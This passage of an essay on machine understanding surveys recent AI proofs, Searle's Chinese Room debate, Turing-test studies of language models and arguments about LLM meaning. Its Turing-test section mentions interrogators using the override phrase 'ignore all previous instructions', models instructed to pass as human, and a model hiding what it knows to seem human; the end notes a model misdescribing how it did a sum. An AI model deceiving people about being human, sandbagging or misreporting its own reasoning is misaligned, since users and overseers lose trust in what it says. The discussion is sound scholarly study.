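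The possible plans form a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, usually in far more than three dimensions, and if there is a best plan, one can normally be found at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so it matters how many edges apart two corners can be. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether this distance is ever more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, that difference is three, and opposite corners are three edges apart.

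In 2010 Francisco Santos found an example that exceeded Hirsch's limit, though only by about 5%. That left open the *polynomial* Hirsch conjecture that the distance never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing polyhedra whose distances outgrow every such power. Huiberts concludes that no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can be efficient in every case. She adds that this hardly matters in practice, because real programs use other tricks and the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

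The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has. Mathematicians already had methods whose running time grows at a reasonable rate, but those methods took more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits.

People had supplied the questions and a large literature. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that in 2010 he ran Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried and failed to settle the Hirsch problem. But nobody could have told the model the answer. Huiberts says that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. It is harder to say how much help the model had along the way. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's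 AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far its staff steered the work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

More is known about who did what in the most famous case. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. He suggested that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

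The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, with no ordinary paper. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could read that in a day, but computers could check it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They had confirmed that it proved the real Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement with the same name, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step.

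Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can never accept a false proof. These proofs are "relative to set theory", so anyone who relies on them assumes that set theory is consistent. Because of Gödel's second theorem, human mathematicians have to make the same assumption, and they don't seem to have any insight that would let them avoid it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge described the collaboration. He had set the direction, combining two quite different ideas that had worked together in a much simpler "toy" problem, and had guided the work to a setting where they might do so again. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Among dozens of steps that amazed him, he singled out Claude's suggestion of how long a certain chain of transformations should be. The argument also builds on one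 that Sergei Stepanov had devised for an easier, related problem.

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it. But a mathematician has at least as strong a reason to keep the credit for the Riemann hypothesis, and he gave much of it away. He says people contributed the problem, the older ideas and the opening strategy, and Claude found much of the route to the proof. He could not have told Claude how to prove the theorem, because he didn't know.

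### Old ideas in new combinations

A defender of Lovelace can reply that the models only recombine what people have already thought of, and there is some evidence for this. One of OpenAI's October results, a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, excludes zeros from part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper reporting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

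But recombination is a large part of what mathematicians do. In March 2026, months before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, explained why people in his field prize problems like Riemann's. Williams quotes him as saying that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second would be a new combination of old ideas. It is still unclear whether Alpöge and Claude's proof contains a combination that will be useful elsewhere, because the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians have only started to work through it.

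The defender could also point out that every result so far began with a person's instructions, but those instructions no longer have to specify the method or even the result. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which nobody had asked it to do.

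What remains of Lovelace's objection is the claim that machines can't come up with problems worth solving. Riemann and Hirsch each posed a problem that others worked on for generations, and Hirsch's was interesting partly because it might have explained why the simplex method works so well. In all these cases the model started from a problem that people had already decided was worth solving, so we can't tell from its success whether it could have thought of the problem.

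## Searle's Chinese Room: right answers without understanding

Turing proposed to judge a machine by its answers. In 1980 John Searle described a case in which all the answers are right but, he argued, whatever produces them understands nothing. He had in mind a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer questions like this too, because its programmers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants.

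Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of such programs. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for stating theories of the mind precisely and testing them. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI but wanted to refute strong AI. The journal that published his paper printed more than two dozen commentaries with it.

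### The man and the rule book

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese.

1. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.

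He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules "a program". He eventually gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them. Anyone who reads his answers will find the English and Chinese ones equally good. But he knows that the man in the English story left his hamburger, while he has no idea that the Chinese story has a hamburger in it.

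The man in the room is doing a computer's job when he handles the Chinese symbols. Searle concludes that if the man can run the program without understanding Chinese, no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the program. Similarly, the person who runs Turing's paper machine needn't know that its symbols stand for chess moves. Block's table of conversations was one peculiar program, but Searle lets the programmers write any rules they like, so if he is right, running a cleverer program would not give a computer understanding either.

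Some of Searle's critics said that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less well in German and not at all in Chinese. But he thought the computer's understanding was "zero", the same as his car's.

### From the story to an argument

Searle put the point more formally in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean.

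1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantics: their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, since the man has all the syntax anyone could give him and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle also thinks the claim is a logical truth. Suppose the man gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle says the system has no meaning of its own.

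This is more plausible for a few squiggles than for years of conversation. It would be extraordinarily hard to find an interpretation that turned every exchange into a sensible stock-market prediction, whereas the exchanges readily make sense as Chinese. Searle could reply that somebody outside still has to notice that the Chinese interpretation fits. Much of his disagreement with his critics is about whether meaning requires such an observer.

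Daniel Dennett rejects all three of Searle's premises. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) grants that a program lying on a shelf does nothing, but says that a program running on a fast enough machine can have as much meaning as anything has. He denies that human thoughts have the special built-in meaning Searle attributes to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody by Chalmers. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

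Searle answers objections of this kind by saying that strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant, so its defenders can't appeal to what the hardware does. But they can say that the choice of hardware is irrelevant without saying that hardware does nothing, just as a clock's wheels can be brass or plastic but have to turn.

### Stomachs and storms

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he holds that people are biological machines and that people think. He leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon, and says only that it would not think merely because it ran the right program.

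Searle thinks brains cause minds as stomachs cause digestion. Angiotensin II, for instance, causes some kinds of thirst by making neurons fire in a part of the brain called the hypothalamus. He argues that anything else that produced a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric motor needs enough power to move a car as fast as a petrol engine does. A computer can simulate digestion in perfect detail without digesting any pizza, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so Searle asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

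Searle's comparison with a simulated storm works if understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. But simulating some things does produce the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces a real total. Dennett made a similar point in a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, where he said that a computer that controls an oil refinery really controls it. Searle would say that the adding program prints "4" without knowing that "4" means 4. So the storm illustrates his view well, but it gives people who think understanding is more like adding no reason to change their minds.

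Dennett also asked what the brain's special powers do. Searle had granted that a device made of beer cans could, in principle, control a human body exactly as a brain does. If the device still lacked a mind, the missing powers would make no difference to anything the body did or said. Searle saw nothing odd in that, since a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. An engineer can open the two locomotives and see how they differ, but Searle did not say what to look for in a head.

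### Does the whole room understand?

Searle called the reply he heard most often the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and a lot of scratch paper, and that the whole system understands it. They dispute Searle's support for the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

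Searle found it hard to take seriously the idea that a man who knows no Chinese could, together with some "bits of paper", understand it. Dennett thought the phrase made the system sound trivial. The program would have to pass any Turing test, so he suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He added that a person enjoys a pizza even though no part of the person does.

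Searle answers the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The man is now the whole system, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that the system doesn't know either, because there is nothing in it that isn't in the man.

But something in a man can do what the man himself can't. In Copeland's example, part of a person's brain may solve equations to catch a cricket ball, even though the person couldn't write them down. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy calls Searle's man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll, after Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde understands no Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll might, if the process met certain other conditions for understanding.

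David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, illustrates this with personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle's height or his breakfast. The rule book might also produce replies in Korean from someone who remembers a different childhood and says she knows no Chinese. The Chinese speaker's beliefs and the Korean speaker's beliefs could not belong to one mind, and neither set is Searle's. Cole and others conclude that strong AI should claim only that running the program creates a mind that understands, distinct from both the man and the machinery. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

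Searle had considered an early version. He said that the supposed second mind knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He argued that the only reason to believe in it is that the answers would pass the Turing Test, and whether passing is enough is what is in dispute. He added that stomachs may understand too if taking something in, processing it and putting something out is enough for understanding.

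Searle is right that his critics have not shown that there is a second mind. But he set out to prove that there couldn't be one, and he relies on the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. The man would say the same thing even if there were a second mind.

### A robot with a man inside

Other critics accept that nobody could learn what a hamburger is while shut in a room with symbols. They suggest putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. They agree that syntax is not sufficient for semantics but deny that a robot has only syntax, so Searle could be right about programs by themselves and robots could still understand.

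Searle remarks that this gives up the idea that thinking is nothing but handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more squiggles to handle.

In one of the original commentaries, Jerry Fodor replied that a little man passing notes is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but that this doesn't show every kind of link is wrong. Many philosophers since have held that a state gets its meaning from its causes. Roughly, something in a head or a computer means "kiwi" if kiwis cause it in the right way and the creature or machine uses it to keep track of them. No part inside has to know about the connection, just as no single neuron in a birdwatcher has to know about birds. On this kind of theory,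 it hardly matters that Searle doesn't know where his symbols come from.

Searle doesn't accept these theories. He thinks a state can have a meaning of its own only if its owner could be conscious of it. Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness and that the talk of syntax and semantics is a distraction. That seems a little unfair, because Searle does ask how the symbols get their meaning when he discusses the robot case. But Dennett's reading explains why adding cameras never satisfies Searle, since a camera doesn't obviously make anything conscious.

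### Pipes, chips and gymnasiums

Some critics attack the premise about syntax directly, by suggesting a program so detailed that running it would be sufficient for understanding. The program imitates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the story. Anyone who says that this machine doesn't understand seems to need to explain why the speaker does.

Searle thought this an odd suggestion from a believer in strong AI, which was supposed to explain the mind without studying the brain. In reply, he imagined the man operating a set of water pipes with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rule book tells the man which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

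The man's ignorance no longer proves much here, since he only turns taps. Cole points out that the case relies on a feeling that waterworks can't understand anything, the same feeling Leibniz appealed to with his mill. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on AI, notes that one could argue in the same way that brains don't understand, because they work by changing the concentrations of meaningless chemicals.

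The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed the kind of program it used. The brain, they said, is a network of many simple units working at the same time, and a machine built like that might do better. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit. He also pointed out that a machine doing one thing at a time can compute anything such a network can.

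A Soviet writer, Anatoly Mickevich, had told nearly the same story in 1961. In his version, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Churchlands thought that a big enough gymnasium of people might understand, since a whole brain understands English even though none of its neurons does. Searle agreed that this was possible, but said the understanding would have nothing to do with computation.

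### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a harder case in his 1980 commentary. Surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old cells did. She goes on talking as before. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, she would at some point "stop meaning anything by it", and her words would become noises the circuits made.

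Chalmers later developed this into an argument about experience. If she were eating strawberries throughout and the taste disappeared all at once, a single cell among billions would have made the difference between a full experience and none. If the taste faded, at some stage she would barely taste the strawberries but sincerely call them delicious, so she would be wrong about her own experience while alert and reasoning normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the taste would remain. He is arguing against Searle's claim that a mind depends on more than how its parts are organised.

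Searle considered such cases in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He thought it possible that the patient would feel herself going blind and want to say so, but hear her own voice calmly say that she saw a red object. However, her chips are in the same states that her neurons would have been in if she could see perfectly well. No change in her head could be the new thought "I am going blind", unless thoughts can change while everything the brain does stays the same.

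The argument does not prove Chalmers right, because strange things are sometimes true. Searle could also accept that the woman still tastes her strawberries, since he never denied that silicon might have the necessary powers. He would then have to say that her chips have those powers for some reason other than the job they do. But Chalmers's argument would work equally well for chips of any material that did the same job.

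### How anyone knows about anyone else

Some of Searle's critics answered him much as Turing had answered Jefferson. They argued that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. They were asking how Searle could justify applying his premise that minds have semantics to other people but not to the machine.

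Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He said understanding can't be just computation and the right output, because those can occur without it. The distinction is fair, but his answer depends on the Chinese Room argument having already succeeded.

Searle argued that we credit apes and dogs with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. If a robot behaved like a person, he would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind too, until he found out that it was running a formal program.

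Dennett asks how Searle knows that all human brains produce understanding. Perhaps the brains of left-handed people only imitate it. Asking them would not help, because they would say they understood whether they did or not. Searle can reasonably answer that left-handed brains are very like his own. That answer helps him less with creatures from another planet, who might have the same difficulty with us. The psychologist Steven Pinker recalls a science fiction story in which aliens discover that our heads are full of meat and can't believe that we think.

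If a perfect imitator could lack understanding, it is also hard to explain why understanding evolved. No predator or mate could have told the imitator from a creature that understood, so natural selection could not have favoured the one that understood. Perhaps growing a brain that understands was the easiest way to get the behaviour, but then understanding would be useful, at least in animals.

### How slow the room would be

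Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. He thinks it does this partly by hiding how big and slow the room would be. In 1987 he cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain carries out about 10^15 operations a second. A man following one rule every second without rest would need about 32 million years to do what a brain does in one second. Someone who pictures a man with a few baskets of symbols is imagining a far smaller and faster system.

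The Churchlands illustrated the point with an analogy to light. A man in a dark room has heard that light consists of electromagnetic waves, so he waves a magnet about. The room stays dark, and he concludes that the theory is false. The theory is true, however, and he would see light if he could wave the magnet some 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands think that people who look at the slow shuffling of symbols and see no understanding may be making the same mistake. Their objection allows that the premise about syntax may be true, but disputes the intuition that leads people to believe it.

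Searle replied that the cases differ because physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves cause everything that light does, whereas symbols as such have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of the program. He thought no amount of research would reveal hidden powers in a 0 or a 1. Dennett would say, as before, that a running program is a physical process with plenty of powers.

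The critics disagree about whether speed matters in itself. Dennett says it is "of the essence" for intelligence, since a creature that takes a year to notice a tiger is not intelligent in any useful way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks a very slow system could still think. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right, but the Churchlands' argument doesn't require speed to be essential, only that nobody has reliable intuitions about a room that takes millions of years to produce a greeting. That also means nobody can tell by intuition that such a room would understand.

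### What philosophers say about the room

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists one as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a summary of the results by the blogger SelfAwarePatterns, 67% said it doesn't and 18% said it does.

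Dennett had given a very different impression in a letter to The New York Review of Books some fifteen years after Searle published the argument. He said the argument was popular with non-experts, although "just about everyone who knows anything about the field dismissed it long ago". He may have meant a narrower field, since the survey included philosophers who work on other subjects.

However, the 67% don't all agree with Searle, whose conclusion covers every possible program, not just the room the survey asked about. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand but still thought the argument was bad, and anyone who thinks the computer needs a robot body can take the same position. In the same survey, 33% favoured functionalism about consciousness, nearly twice as many as said the room understands. A functionalist can say that a man with a rule book lacks the right inner organisation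 but that some other machine might have it.

### Why the argument doesn't protect anyone's job

Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If they weren't, the people outside could tell that something was wrong, and the story would not work against Turing. So someone who accepts everything Searle says can still expect programs to do any amount of thinking work as well as people do.

In 1982 Searle wrote that a robot run by beer cans could in principle "simulate human behavior exactly" without having any mental states. In the same letter, he said he was enthusiastic about weak AI. He also had no patience with people who grant that a computer can do arithmetic but say it will never have a sense of humour, and he agreed with AI researchers that this was moving the goalposts. In his view, a computer can produce both sums and jokes without understanding either.

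Searle says that his desk adding machine can calculate but understands nothing. Offices bought such machines anyway, and electronic computers later took over the work of the human "computers" whom Turing had spoken about in 1947. A clerk could have been right that a machine didn't know what a number was and still have lost her job to it.

Dennett noticed that people treat two claims as one: that no program is sufficient by itself to produce a mind, and that nobody could program a digital computer to control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. Searle confirmed to him in a letter that he was making only the first claim. Dennett, who defended strong AI, thought the first claim was incoherent but that the second might be true, because electronic computers might turn out to be too slow. He was ready to bet that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the robot in *Star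 Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it somewhere.

The confusion is easy to fall into. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* opened by describing the Chinese Room as an argument against "the possibility of true artificial intelligence". A reader who takes "true" to mean "very good" will misunderstand the argument. Dennett suspected that some people are sure of Searle's conclusion because they "so intensely want it to be true", though his only evidence was the strong feelings he had met.

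Suppose the senior partner at the law firm has read Searle and reasons as follows:

- The program doesn't understand contracts.
- Nobody can write a good brief without understanding contracts.
- Therefore the program can't write a good brief.

She can take the first line from Searle, but not the second. His example goes against the second line, because the person in it answers questions perfectly without understanding them. She may believe that line for some other reason, but then it is a prediction about briefs, and the good one on her desk is evidence against it. She would have to admit either that a program can write a good brief without understanding contracts or that this program understands them.

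In some work, people may want the understanding itself. A widow who talks to a priest may want somebody to understand her grief, and a program that only says the right things would not give her that, however much it comforted her. The Americans who told Friis and Riley that they objected to automating the clergy, even if AI did the job better, may have felt something similar. If Searle is right, running the right program isn't enough to produce understanding. Whether priests keep their jobs for that reason depends on how many people care about a difference that, by Searle's own account, they couldn't detect in conversation.

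The partner might draw a more modest conclusion from Searle's argument. When a junior lawyer handles ten contracts well, she assumes that he understands contracts and trusts him with the eleventh, even if it is unusual. If the program understands nothing, she can't assume this of it, and she would be sensible to test it on unusual contracts before relying on it. But Searle would say that a program understands nothing whether it gets every contract right or every contract wrong, so she can't learn from his argument whether hers will get them right.

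## Whether language models that pass the Turing Test understand anything

When Searle wrote about the Chinese Room, no machine could pass for a person in conversation. Several companies now have machines that can, so his followers and Turing's can disagree about an actual case. Researchers can also examine what happens inside these machines, which might show more about whether they understand anything than their conversations do.

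### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known tests, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in 2025 and added a longer test in the published version. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two "witnesses", a person and a program, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The median length of the 1,023 games was eight messages.

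The programs were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1) and ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. Every language model received instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the person.

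| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who were only guessing would choose the program as the human half the time. With the persona, both models reached or came statistically close to that rate in both groups, and GPT-4.5 was well above it. Without the persona, the students usually identified the models.

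Turing predicted that machines would fool interrogators in at least 30% of five-minute games. Even ELIZA came quite close, so reaching 30% is evidently not much of an achievement. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

GPT-4.5's score is strange for another reason. Interrogators judged it human in 73% of its games, whereas a perfect imitation would have won only half. They therefore did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but took it as a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and AI systems are like, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have scored as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

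### Longer games, and one in Finnish

Five minutes is short, and other tests have been even easier for the machine. In a one-to-one version, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, though they judged real people to be human more often. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a program. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a program.

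Jones and Bergen therefore ran their three-party test again with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time didn't enable people to identify the language models, which is some evidence that the first result wasn't due only to a lack of time.

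All of these interrogators spoke English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it has less Finnish text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Their preregistered prediction was wrong. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, the judges' final choice was correct in 17 and incorrect in 16, and they were undecided in three.

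Their games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes rather than five minutes, but each judge was also answering someone else's questions and asked only about five questions on average. There were so few games that judges might still be able to pick out the person about two times in three. It would take more games to show that Finns can't tell the difference, though they plainly didn't find it easy.

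Machines still seem to be distinguishable from people when researchers test many abilities together. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours, and found a narrowing gap between machines and people.

### What the persona prompt gives away

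The same models did much worse without the persona, so one could suspect that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test and the models only followed their directions. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind. A language model without any would fail because it would admit to being a language model. That seems right, since an actor can still act when someone else wrote the character. Turing also assumed that programmers would prepare the machine for the game.

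Playing a part well is different from knowing which part to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models may have less ability "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the other player's answers. So a later model could work out a convincing part for itself, at least with that much help.

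The interrogators' questions matter more for judging understanding. Turing imagined interrogators setting sums and chess problems and asking about sonnets. In 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators made small talk about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model abandon its role. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style.

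The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a person, and when they went by language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. In Jones and Bergen's games, a witness who didn't know something that any AI would know was probably a person, and this was one of the more reliable clues. A model could therefore improve its chances of passing by hiding what it knew, much as Turing's machine would get some sums wrong on purpose.

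Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing Test now measures how humanlike a program seems, and that this is no longer the same as intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen go further, treating it as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular group. In earlier research using the same kind of game, people of Somali descent who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, but this didn't show that they couldn't think.

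Segersven and Henttonen also argue that critics like Searle and Block underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. It does take a lot, but Searle's Chinese room argument already assumes that the room converses perfectly. Even for Turing's followers, a five-minute chat about someone's weekend is weak evidence of understanding, and an oral examination would be a better test of the models.

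### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020, when language models were much weaker, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted Searle's argument to such models. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

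The octopus is good at small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can send back something encouraging, because B replied that way to A's other inventions. But it doesn't know what coconuts are and can't build the catapult. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. A asks how to use them, but the octopus has no useful reply, and A comes to harm.

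Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. The octopus has access only to the words, so they concluded that it could not learn their meaning, however many messages it intercepted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the argument to a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. In his example, a person who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in more Chinese. Harnad thought that at some point a symbol has to connect to something that isn't a symbol.

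The bear example is a prediction about performance, and it has not held up for language models. Bender and Koller tried the request for help on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its replies were useless. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the example can point out that these models learned from thousands of descriptions of bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But a defender who says this concedes that a system can learn to give A the right advice from text alone.

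Other philosophers have defended the claim about meaning without relying on the bear example or predicting that models will fail at any task. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind. On this view, a legal brief written by a model is no more about a contract than a horse-shaped cloud is about horses, although a lawyer could still learn something true by reading the brief. The argument is valid, but the premise that models lack these intentions is partly a claim about what goes on inside them.

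Other writers think this is more than one question. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, which is why it was news that they are the same planet. The octopus lacks meaning if meaning is reference, because it has no contact with the things the words refer to. But if meaning includes sense, the model may have some, since it has learned much about how expressions relate to each other.

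### Whether text contains a map of the world

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence against the octopus argument. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which gives the word a position in a space. Words that people use in similar ways lie close together, so "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "contract". A model trained on pictures gives each image a position in a space of its own. Researchers have found that the two arrangements are similar enough to map one onto the other, and that they can then use a word's position to find the right pictures. Similarly, someone with two maps of one country in different scripts could match most of the towns by their positions, even if they could read only one script.

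Patterns in text contain information about how things in the world resemble one another, and a system that learns the patterns learns some of that information. The octopus story makes this hard to see because two people's messages contain so little of it.

It is less clear that having a map with the right shape amounts to understanding. In 1928 Max Newman, the mathematician from Turing's 1952 broadcast, criticised Bertrand Russell's theory of knowledge by pointing out that any large enough collection of things can be arranged to have a given structure. A pattern of relations by itself therefore doesn't determine what it is a pattern of. Searle made a similar point when he said that the same symbols could stand for chess moves or stock prices.

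*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests a way past this problem. A correspondence between a model's inner states and the world might give those states their content if the model uses the correspondence and succeeds because of it. Similarly, a map represents something to its owner when she steers by it, but not while it sits in a drawer. But a model that handles only text seems to have no tasks in the world to succeed at. This matters less now that engineers also train many models on images and connect them to tools for editing files or buying things. Bender and Koller's argument was only about systems trained solely on the form of language. Searle, however, would treat the images and tools as more symbols coming in and going out, as he treated the robot's camera.

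### Similar verdicts, different reasons

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes how he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications followed patterns in language. He reports a similar result for moral dilemmas and concludes that a model cannot represent truth at all. He compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patients' reports but has never encountered a body.

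The difference in the justifications may be real, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. He treats a justification as evidence of how a judgment came about, but it often isn't. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of their models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

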